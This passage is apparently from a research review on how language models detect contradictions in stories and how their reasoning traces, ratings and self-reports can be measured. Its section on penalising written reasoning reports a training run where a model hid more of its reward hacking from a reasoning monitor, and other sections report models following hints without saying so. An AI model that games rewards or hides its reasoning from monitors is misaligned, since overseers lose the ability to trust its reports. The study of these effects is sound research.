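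A story can also rule out the repair. If the rating falls when the narrator adds that Mary does not intend to give up her diet, the model had probably assumed that she had given it up. But the added sentence also makes the contradiction more prominent, so some consistent stories should include it as a control.

A model may never use a thought it writes in its trace, which is the most troubling possibility for anyone who wants to learn from traces. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) offers evidence that this happens. The researchers compared the steps in models' traces with an internal signal of which answer the model was heading towards, and classified about 168,000 steps where the two didn't match. Most often, the signal had already settled and the model kept writing steps that barely changed it.

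When they then replaced the text of such steps, the accuracy of the final answers fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. It was hard to tell from the text that the useless steps were useless. Three language models that read only the text agreed well with each other, but put 82% of the cases they inspected in a different category. Likewise, a sentence about a cheeseburger could read as a serious objection but come too late to affect the rating.

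### Testing what a trace leaves out

A reasoning trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the answer. It can be unfaithful by including steps that had no influence on the answer or by leaving out something that did. Omissions are easier to demonstrate because researchers can introduce the influence themselves.

Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A when it sees the hint, the hint influenced it. The researchers then check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and others used planted cues like this in 2023 to show that models' written reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in 2025.

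*Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a later study by Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, examined how training changes these omissions. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for following hints to wrong answers. Afterwards, an ordinary model followed a hint without mentioning its influence in 88% of responses, compared with 6% for a model they had first taught to acknowledge such influence. The model with this earlier training mentioned the influence 94% of the time, compared with 10% for the ordinary one. How much a trace reveals therefore depends heavily on what developers have trained the model to write.

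Paired stories are already set up like a hint test, with Mary's ten years of vegetarianism as the hint. If a model rates the vegetarian version lower but never mentions her diet in the trace, the trace omits something that affected the rating. De Langis and colleagues could run this test on their existing traces, looking for a difference in ratings that recurs across many stories.

Hints can't show whether a sentence in the trace had any influence, so researchers have to edit the trace to find out. They could delete the objection about the cheeseburger and let the model continue many times, do the same after deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length, and compare the ratings. Higher ratings without the objection would be good evidence that the objection had lowered the rating.

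An unchanged rating is harder to interpret, because the model can work out the same objection again from the story, in words or silently, and the trace may repeat the objection elsewhere, as R1's did with the yarn. Researchers could also try the reverse, by inserting an objection to the cheeseburger into a trace about the Mary who eats anything. If that rating fell, it would suggest that the written words can move a rating even without a real contradiction. The model might instead reject the inserted sentence as false, which would show that it was checking its trace against the story.

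### Penalising what a model writes

The most recent evidence about omissions comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). It includes an analysis of a small training run, separate from any production model, that applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

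*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the report in which terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training. But the model wasn't taking fewer shortcuts, since features of its solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

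Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes a passage saying that the company's policy is to avoid training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning.

Nobody has shown that the same thing happens with contradictions in stories. But if training discouraged a model from objecting to a text, the objections might disappear from its traces while the contradictions still affected its activations and perhaps its ratings. A researcher who looked only at the traces would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped detecting the contradictions.

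A trace that doesn't mention a contradiction probably tells us most when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing. On thezvi's reading of the report, Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. If a model never adds up a contradictory map's distances in its trace, it probably hasn't found the conflict. But a model may well notice the conflict over Mary's cheeseburger without writing anything down, so a trace that doesn't mention it is weak evidence that the model missed it. Even if the trace does mention the conflict, we don't know whether those words affected the rating.

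## How should a model be asked about inconsistencies, and how should its replies be scored?

When Winograd and Johnston asked children increasingly pointed questions about stories that contained an error, the share of readings in which a child mentioned the error rose from 41% to 80%. A language model's detection rate probably depends on the question too. Researchers therefore need several questions, from vague to specific, and a scoring method that doesn't reward a model for objecting to everything.

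### A ladder of questions for models

| Request | Example | What a good reply can show | What the request gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral task | "Summarise this story." | The model mentions the conflict unprompted | Nothing |
| Open comment | "Do you have any comments?" | The model considers the conflict worth mentioning | There may be something to mention |
| Overall rating | "How coherent is this story, from 1 to 7?" | The conflict affects a judgement of the text | Coherence matters |
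| Yes-or-no question | "Does this story contradict itself?" | The model can tell the two versions apart | There may be a contradiction |
| Locating | "Quote the sentences that conflict, if any do." | The model has found the right passages | A contradiction would lie in particular sentences |
| Explaining | "Explain the contradiction, if there is one." | The model knows why the passages conflict | The contradiction would need a reason |
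| Repairing | "Add a sentence that removes the contradiction, if there is one." | The model knows what would make both passages true | The contradiction may be only apparent |

Mentioning the conflict while summarising the story is strong evidence that a model flagged it without help. Silence is weak evidence that it didn't, since most people summarising Mary's story wouldn't mention the conflict either. With the more specific requests, failure tells us more than success. A model that can't quote the conflicting sentences on request probably can't find them, but one that can may have looked for them only because it was asked.

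It is safer to ask a model each question in a new conversation, because a model that has just written that everything makes sense may stick to that answer when it is next asked about contradictions. Researchers can't do the same with schoolchildren, because a child who has heard nine questions can't forget them.

A request to explain the contradiction should also include the words "if there is one". Without them, a model that has read the consistent version has no correct way to comply. If a model repairs the story by suggesting that Mary gave up her diet last month, it has understood what would make the story consistent. But it may have thought of this only when asked, so the repair doesn't show that it had assumed the same thing when it gave the story a 6.

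### Judging the whole story or each sentence

A rating of a whole story reflects its many good sentences as well as the odd one. *COHESENTIA* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023) compared such ratings with judgements of single sentences. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote 500 short stories, and seven trained raters judged them in two ways. In one, raters read the whole story and scored its coherence from 0 to 100. In the other, raters saw one sentence at a time, decided whether it was coherent with the story so far and, if not, picked reasons from a list. They couldn't look ahead or change earlier answers, and they scored the whole story only at the end.

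Their final scores agreed more after the sentence-by-sentence procedure (0.86) than when they scored the story straight away (0.66), on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance.

The raters' list of reasons distinguished sentences that don't connect with the previous ones from sentences that contradict the story or general knowledge. Stories with more unconnected sentences got lower overall scores (a correlation of −0.81), and the link was weaker for contradictions (−0.63). Connection problems were also more common in these stories, which may explain part of the difference. Still, human raters don't seem to treat contradictions as the most serious problem for a story's coherence, so a model that takes off only a point for the cheeseburger in Mary's story may not be far from how they would score it.

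Maimon and Tsarfaty also tested GPT-3.5 without any training on the task. It scored 72% at deciding whether sentences were coherent but only 24% at placing whole stories on a five-level scale. They conclude that the model can assess single sentences but struggles with longer contexts. The gap between the two scores exaggerates this difference, because guessing is right much more often with two options than with five.

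Researchers could apply the sentence-by-sentence method to paired stories by cutting each story off after each sentence in turn and asking about the last sentence shown, in a new conversation each time. Because they would ask about every sentence, the question wouldn't reveal which one mattered. But a story cut off after the cheeseburger would omit the next sentence, where a reader of the full story might find an explanation.

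### Why each inconsistent story needs a matched one

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, show that a detection rate can be badly misleading on its own. They studied judges, language models that check other models' answers. The answers cited internet technical standards, which are often replaced by newer ones. Each faulty answer cited a standard that was already out of date on the day the question asked about. For each of these, the researchers made a matched control by moving the question's date to before the standard was replaced, which made the same answer correct.

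In a pilot, Qwen2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faulty answers, about the same number as far stronger models. But it also flagged 43 of the 48 matched controls as out of date, because it objected to old standards regardless of the date in the question. After two worked examples were added to the prompt, one of which showed a correct answer passing the check, it flagged only 5 of the controls. Its score implies that it still caught 43 of the faults.

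Shah and colleagues also used controls they call decoys, in which a newer standard updates the cited one without replacing it, so the answer is still correct. Their four main judges each wrongly flagged between 6 and 9 of 48 decoys, always when the two standards had nearly identical titles. A few of these objections were defensible, because the update introduced a new version of the same protocol.

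In a decoy version of Mary's story, Mary would still be a vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger, but she would order it for her brother. This would help test whether a model merely reacts to "vegetarian" and "cheeseburger" appearing together. The usual consistent version can't test this because Mary isn't a vegetarian in it.

Matching is important for probabilities too. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) studied 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and found that probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences aren't paired, since a sentence's probability also depends on its meaning. This supports comparing perplexity only between two versions of the same story.

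### Separating sensitivity from bias

Once every inconsistent text has a consistent partner, two rates summarise a model's flags: the hit rate *H*, which is the share of inconsistent texts it flags, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of consistent texts it flags. Psychologists combine the two using signal detection theory, which assumes that each text gives the model some amount of evidence for an inconsistency, and that the model flags the text if the evidence passes a threshold. It also assumes that the amount of evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of text, with the curve for inconsistent texts shifted towards stronger evidence.

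Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Bias, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

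The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A *d′* of 0 means that the model flags both kinds of text equally often. A positive *c* means that the model is biased against flagging, and a negative *c* means that it is biased towards flagging.

Take two invented models:

| | *H* | *F* | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
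|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Model B | 40% | 4% | −0.25 | −1.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Model B catches fewer than half as many inconsistencies as Model A, but it is better at distinguishing inconsistent texts from consistent ones. If its threshold were lowered until it flagged 60% of consistent texts, as Model A does, the theory predicts that it would catch about 96% of the inconsistent ones.

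Applying the formulas to the plot-hole results confirms that extra reasoning mainly changed o3-mini's bias. From medium to high effort, its *c* fell from 0.75 to 0.16, while its *d′* fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Claude 3.7's *d′* rose from 1.02 without reasoning to 1.35 with it. Treated as a single reader, the adults in Frick and Schüler's experiments had a *d′* of about 1.8 to 2.1 and a *c* of about 0.6 to 0.75, which reflects their reluctance to flag anything.

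In a small sample, a model may never flag a consistent text, which makes *F* 0 and *z*(*F*) infinite. A common remedy, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of texts. With 25 consistent stories and no false alarms, *F* becomes 0.5/26, or about 2%. A single false alarm would raise *F* to 4% and lower *d′* by about 0.3, so a study with 25 pairs can't rank models whose scores are close.

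Researchers also shouldn't treat *d′* as a fixed property of a model, because it can change with the prompt. Qwen2.5 32B had a *d′* of about −0.1 with the plain prompt and 2.5 with the two worked examples. The examples changed what the model objected to, as well as making it more reluctant to object.

### Why average ratings mislead

Suppose a model rates every consistent story 7 and every inconsistent story 6. The average gap is one point, but the ratings separate the two versions perfectly. Another model rates half of the consistent stories 7 and the rest 3, and half of the inconsistent stories 5 and the rest 1. Its average gap is two points, but it rates some inconsistent stories higher than some consistent ones.

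A better measure is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent story gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(r_{\text{con}} > r_{\text{inc}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{con}} = r_{\text{inc}})$$

The first model has an AUC of 1 and the second 0.75, where chance is 0.5. AUC is the area under a curve that plots hit rates against false-alarm rates. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that every level of a rating scale can serve as a threshold. Counting every rating below 7 as a flag gives one pair of rates, counting every rating below 6 gives another, and so on. The area doesn't depend on assuming bell curves.

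In the study by de Langis and colleagues, the R1-distilled Llama's average ratings for the consistent and inconsistent versions were only 0.20 apart. The model might have rated the inconsistent version a full point lower in five of the 25 pairs and the same in the rest. Or it might have rated the inconsistent version slightly lower in every pair, averaged over its 30 prompts, which would be a small but reliable effect. To tell which happened, researchers would need to report how often the inconsistent version got the lower rating.

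*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a real case in which flags and ratings diverge. In pilot work, four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and rated their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated the two kinds of message fairly well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, but it rarely called a message AI-written. With every version of the prompt, it flagged at most 16% of the AI-written messages, so its flags alone would suggest that it could hardly recognise them.

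But a high AUC doesn't make the ratings useful to someone with only one story. A person who sees a 6 for Mary's story can't tell that it signals a contradiction unless they know the same model gives consistent stories a 7.

### Flagging the right thing for the right reason

A model can flag Mary's story because of the cheeseburger or for an unrelated reason, such as its ending. To separate these cases, researchers can ask the model to quote the conflicting sentences. Tan and colleagues propose scoring the quotations by precision, the share of quoted sentences that belong to the conflict, and recall, the share of the conflict's sentences that the model quotes. If two of a story's ten sentences conflict, a model that quotes all ten has 100% recall but 20% precision, while one that quotes only one of the two has 100% precision but 50% recall.

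A model can quote the right passage and still give the wrong reason for objecting to it. Shah and colleagues first tried their method on rules about rooftop solar power in India, using answers that cited clauses no longer in force. Qwen2.5 14B objected to 62% of these faulty answers and Gemma 4 26B to 76%. When an objection also had to name the clause and state that it was no longer in force, the figures fell to 33% and 24%. Nearly all of the objections to faulty answers named the right clause, so the drop was mostly due to wrong reasons. The models also objected to 40% and 45% of the matched correct answers.

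These numbers illustrate the problem but don't measure it reliably. Shah and colleagues checked 40 of the supposedly correct answers and found that only 23 were correct, so some of the false alarms may have been fair criticism. Their automatic scorer also agreed with a human on only 35 of 50 replies (70%), far below the 95% they had planned to require. Most of the disagreements were about whether a reply had the wrong clause or the wrong reason. They kept the scorer because its decisions followed the written rule, and concluded that people find the rule hard to apply. They treat this part of the study as descriptive.

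Their results on internet standards are more reliable, and there the right-reason rule mattered mainly for correct answers. When given both standards to read, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most one of their catches under this rule. But Claude objected to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the current standard, and none of its objections claimed that the standard was out of date. Researchers should therefore apply the same rule to hits and false alarms. If only an objection to the cheeseburger counts as a hit, then a claim that the consistent version contradicts itself should count as a false alarm, but a complaint about its dull prose shouldn't.

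Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, used one language model to check the reasons another gave for its choices. GPT-4o first wrote a flawed answer to each question, with one planted error such as a made-up fact, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing exception. A judge model then saw the correct and the flawed answer, chose the better one and explained its choice in two to four sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the explanation only if the judge had chosen correctly. An explanation passed if it identified the planted error. It failed if it only praised the better answer in general terms or named some other error.

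The evaluator agreed with a human on 91.7% of 120 rationales. This figure is probably too high, because the human could see the evaluator's decisions. In all ten disagreements, the evaluator rejected a rationale that the human accepted, and six of these concerned missing exceptions. The evaluator's prompt gave the type of error but didn't describe the error, so the evaluator had to work out what was missing. For Mary's story, researchers could give the evaluator the two conflicting sentences.

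Scoring rationales only when the choice is correct can also make a weak judge look better than it is. On a set of difficult questions, 75% of the GPT-4o-mini rationales scored this way passed, although the model rarely chose correctly. Li and colleagues therefore also calculate how often a judge both chooses correctly and gives the right reason, which was only 20% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The equivalent for contradictions is the share of all inconsistent stories that a model both flags and explains correctly.

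### Wording, order and room for a comment

The wording of a question can shift a model's threshold with little effect on its ability to distinguish. Laubrock found that swapping the order of the answer options changed the threshold (*c*) by 0.78 on average and the ability to distinguish (*d′*) by only 0.16. Most of the models with post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) also overreacted when the prompt stated how common AI-written texts were. Telling a model that some of the stories contain mistakes might have a similar effect when it is looking for contradictions.

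Researchers can check for a tendency to say yes by varying the question across models or conversations, asking "Is this story consistent?" in some and "Does this story contradict itself?" in others. If a model says yes to both questions about the same story, its judgment depends on how the question is worded.

When a model is asked which of two stories contradicts itself, the order of the stories also matters. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model chooses by position rather than content, its accuracy measures only the strength of that preference. Li and colleagues showed model judges every pair of answers in both orders and counted a judge as robust only if it was right both times. On one set of 139 difficult questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 51% of the time, but it was right in both orders on only 39% of the questions.

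A model may fail to report a conflict because the reply format has no option for it. In their main experiment, Shah and colleagues gave judges the text of both standards along with a record that wrongly listed the old one as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of 24 such faults from the texts alone. With the wrong record in the prompt, it caught one and raised no objection in the other 23 replies. The list of permitted objections didn't include a conflict between the record and the texts. When the researchers added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults.

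The new option may have prompted Gemini to look for a conflict, but Gemini almost never used it for correct answers. The other three judges used it for three faults or fewer, so the format doesn't explain why they didn't report conflicts.

Asking for only a number is an even narrower format. Letting the model comment first, as Li and colleagues did with their rationales, changes the test because the comment can influence the rating. A comment written afterwards can't affect the rating, but the model may make it fit the number it has already given. The cleanest design compares three conditions on the same stories: a number alone, a number followed by a comment, and a comment followed by a number.

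### Asking the model or measuring its probabilities

Instead of asking a model about inconsistencies, researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to the text. The support for this method comes from work on grammar. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that models did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. A wrong answer to such a question therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Hu and Frank (2024) argued in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that a question places demands on a model beyond the ability it is meant to test, and that smaller models handle those demands less well.

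Later results are less favourable to probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on sentences whose meaning depends on emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers "Who got the book?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" doesn't. Every model's probabilities were better than chance, and small models did much worse when asked. But several larger Gemma 4 models did far better when they had to choose between the two sentences than when they were scored by their probabilities.

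Pasternak thinks this is because models rarely write emphasised words without a reason, so the emphasis makes both sentences improbable and obscures the difference between them. He tested this by marking the emphasis with random symbols, which made the sentences even stranger. The probabilities then lost proportionally more accuracy than the choices did. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all", also found that prompted answers were usually more accurate than probabilities. It concludes that the two methods capture substantially different aspects of a model's behaviour.

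For contradictions too, neither measuring a model's probabilities nor asking it directly is the true measure, and comparing the two is most useful when both use the same pairs of stories. If a model assigns the cheeseburger a lower probability in the vegetarian version but doesn't call that version contradictory when asked, it may have detected the conflict without reporting it, or the lower probability may only reflect that the cheeseburger is unexpected.

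Pasternak also shows how to measure a prompted judgement without a fixed threshold. Instead of taking the model's one-word reply, he reads off the probabilities of both possible replies. Applied to the question "Does this story contradict itself?", his rule would count a pair as correct if

$$\log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{inc}) + \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{con}) > \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{con}) + \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{inc})$$

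where "inc" and "con" stand for the question together with the inconsistent or the consistent version. A general preference for "no" adds equally to both sides and cancels out. The rule therefore measures only whether the model leans further towards "yes" for the inconsistent version. A model could get every pair right while its most probable reply was always "no", so researchers should report the actual replies as well.

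A reasoning-tuned model's probability of answering "yes" also depends on the trace the model has just written, so researchers would have to generate many traces for each story and average the probabilities.

### When people disagree about the contradiction

All of these scores assume that someone knows which texts are inconsistent, but people can disagree about this. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) uses 275 pairs of statements from an earlier project in which 100 people labelled each pair. "Contradiction" was the most common label for every pair, but no pair got a unanimous verdict, and on average only 62% of people chose that label. For instance, 70 of 100 people saw a contradiction between the news that the American football semi-finals are set and the statement that "they" couldn't disclose when the dates would be set.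 Both could be true if the organisers had fixed the dates but weren't yet free to announce them. Chan and colleagues chose these pairs because they were contentious, so the 62% figure doesn't apply to contradictions in general.

Thirteen models were asked to explain how two seemingly contradictory statements could both be true. In one of the study's examples, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day, perhaps because it is her job to fetch it for her colleagues. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, judged whether each explanation made the second statement likely to be true without contradicting the first. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded about 62% of the time with or without reasoning, while reasoning raised Qwen3.5 9B's success rate from 25% to 51%.

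These rates are approximate. Two of the researchers checked 104 of the explanations themselves and agreed with each other only moderately, about as well as the judge agreed with either of them. The judge also labeled only 195 of the 275 pairs as contradictory.

Their method can test replies to the repair request. Researchers can insert a model's explanation for Mary's cheeseburger into the story and ask other readers or models whether the contradiction is gone. They should run the same test with the consistent version, where the right reply is that nothing needs repair.

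Disagreement among readers also affects how to score flags. Researchers could show each story to a group of people and record what share of them see a contradiction. They could then calculate *d′* from the stories on which nearly everyone agrees and, for the rest, compare how often the model flags each story with that share. If 40% of readers see rain in the desert as a contradiction, a model that flags the story in about 40% of its replies is closer to human judgement than one that flags it every time.

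## When does a report about a text count as introspection?

Any competent reader can report the contradiction in Mary's story, so a model can report it without knowing anything about itself. Whether a report requires introspection depends on what it claims.

| Statement | What it is about | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "The story contradicts itself." | The story | The story itself, and the model's answer for the consistent version |
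| "I noticed it at the cheeseburger." | What the model computed at that sentence | Its activations there, and a sign that the statement depends on them |
| "I would rate this story 5." | What the model does when asked for a rating | Its ratings in separate conversations, and how well an outsider predicts them |

The predicted rating is the easiest claim about the model to check, but a correct prediction is weak evidence of introspection. All six models that de Langis and colleagues tested gave the consistent stories an average rating between 6 and 7, so anyone who guessed 6 would usually be close. Similarly, a model that registers most contradictions will usually be right when it says "I noticed it", even if it says so about every contradiction that somebody points out.

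### Privileged access is not enough

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, since people know whether they are hungry without having to observe their own behaviour.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a less demanding, "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Their example was temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program draws tokens from the model's probabilities. A model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

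Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a patient who reads a thermometer and correctly concludes that they have a fever. They repeated the experiment with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence on request and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

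By this standard, a model's report that "The story contradicts itself" is never introspection, because anyone can easily find that out by reading the story. "I noticed it at the cheeseburger" could count, because an outsider would need the model's activations and a probe to find out where the model noticed the contradiction. But the report would have to be more accurate than an outsider's guess based on how obvious the contradiction is.

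Singh and colleagues' other condition is second-order computation, meaning the report has to come from a representation of the model's own processing, for example that it has just detected a conflict. A representation of the task, for example that Mary's lunch conflicts with her diet, is first-order and doesn't meet this condition.

A model could have privileged access without introspecting. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule uses information that an outsider lacks, and it may be very accurate, but it only connects a cause to a sentence. In the same way, training might directly link a large change in a model's activations to the words "I noticed something odd". All of a model's outputs depend on its activations, so that dependence can't be what makes a report introspective.

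The researchers admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They do suggest some signs of it. A representation of having detected a conflict should appear with many kinds of conflict, and the model should use it, perhaps by hedging its answer. It should also vary independently of whatever cue usually triggers it. If a diamond ring in Mary's salad activated it as strongly as the cheeseburger, it would probably represent surprise rather than a detected conflict.

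### Labels that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues first applied privileged access to experiments in which models learn to predict facts about their own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues had shown Llama models short accounts of people's actions, some of them unethical. The researchers gave each account one of two labels, which they calculated from the model's activations, for instance with a probe for ethical violations. After enough examples, the models could predict the labels of new accounts, which the researchers took as evidence of introspection.

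But a model could also learn to predict these labels by judging whether the behaviour was unethical. To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so its output depended on the activations but no longer tracked ethics. The models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

Simple classifiers did as well as the models or better on another set of labels, which were based on the main way the activations varied. These classifiers used only the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it.

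The shuffled labels are a harsh test, because a model might be unable to report an arbitrary combination of thousands of numbers but still able to report a state that matters to its task, such as having found a conflict. However, Singh and colleagues claim only that the original results don't require privileged access, and the experiment supports that.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and others, which gave models false statements, such as that George Auriol had worked in London rather than Paris. The study measured how strongly the true and the false answer each showed up in the activations, and sorted the measurements into three classes. The models predicted the classes with 42% to 54% accuracy. Singh and colleagues' best classifiers reached 50% to 57% after seeing only two names from each item, without the sentence containing the error. The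 classifiers had the advantage of training on about 450 items, while the models had 30 examples, but the result still shows that the names contained much of the information needed to predict the classes.

A similar experiment with paired stories would have the same problem if its labels came from a probe for inconsistency at the target sentence, because a model could predict them by judging whether each story was inconsistent. To test introspection, the labels would have to separate stories that look equally inconsistent to a reader but that the model processed differently.

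### Injected thoughts

Researchers can also keep the answer out of the text by putting it directly into the model's activations. Lindsey (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and set four criteria for introspective awareness. These criteria apply to Mary's story as follows.

| Criterion | What "I noticed it at the cheeseburger" would require |
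|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model did register the conflict at that sentence |
| Grounding | If it had not, its report would have been different |
| Internality | It isn't inferring this from something it wrote earlier |
| Metacognitive representation | It represented having noticed the conflict before it put this into words |

Internality is a particular problem for reasoning models, because a model that has written "wait, isn't she a vegetarian?" in its trace can infer from that sentence that it noticed the contradiction.

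To inject the concept of bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the result to the model's activations while it answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word. None of the publicly released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

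This is good evidence that some reports depend on internal states, but the reports are unreliable. Opus 4.1 once denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." So a state can affect a reply that denies it, as it would if a model lowered Mary's rating and then denied noticing any contradiction. The question also helped elicit reports. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection.

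Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to a report about the past. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of what it had meant therefore depended on earlier activations as well as on the conversation. The model was also wrong to accept the word as intentional, since it had never chosen it. Lindsey acknowledges that none of the experiments directly demonstrates a metacognitive representation.

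### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 235B with its reasoning switched off. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. "Apple" made up 75% of its 4,733 wrong guesses.

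If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in later layers. The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then infer or invent what it was. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of human self-reports.

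Even the detections need controls. At one setting that produced many detections, Qwen also reported in 29% of its replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Reports of an injected thought were more common than either, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of them.

This kind of invention would be much harder to expose with Mary's story. A model that detected only that something was odd could reread the story, find the mention of vegetarianism and describe the conflict perfectly. It could not find an injected concept this way, because the concept appears nowhere in the prompt.

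Singh and colleagues examined what models detect when they report an injected thought. They added trials that left the activations alone and instead put a sentence such as "You are obsessed with sushi" in the prompt. When Gemma 3 27B could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, it reported an injection in 11% of trials with a real injection and 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt. That answer is defensible, since the prompt had in a sense put a thought into the model's mind, so the researchers also tried a version with a third option. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows.

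| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

These answers contain some information, because Llama reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a manipulated prompt. But it attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as it reported them correctly. It missed most of the manipulated prompts, even though it could read the sentence about sushi. With the wording used for the study's main results, it distinguished the kinds of trial no better than chance.

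Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to irregularity in general, which they could do without monitoring their activations. They don't rule out introspection. For stories, this means that "I noticed something odd" is a much weaker claim than "I noticed a contradiction". Testing the stronger claim requires stories that are surprising but consistent, because a model with only a general sense of oddness would wrongly report contradictions in them.

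### Do models predict themselves better than others can?

Some of the best evidence for privileged access is behavioural. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about replies they had not yet written, such as what the second letter of their answer would be if they had to name the next animal in a list. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of such questions about its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number about Llama's behaviour.

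On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted GPT-4o's (36.6%). More training examples didn't close the gap. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often (35.4%) than the old (21.7%), although this training had included no questions about the model itself.

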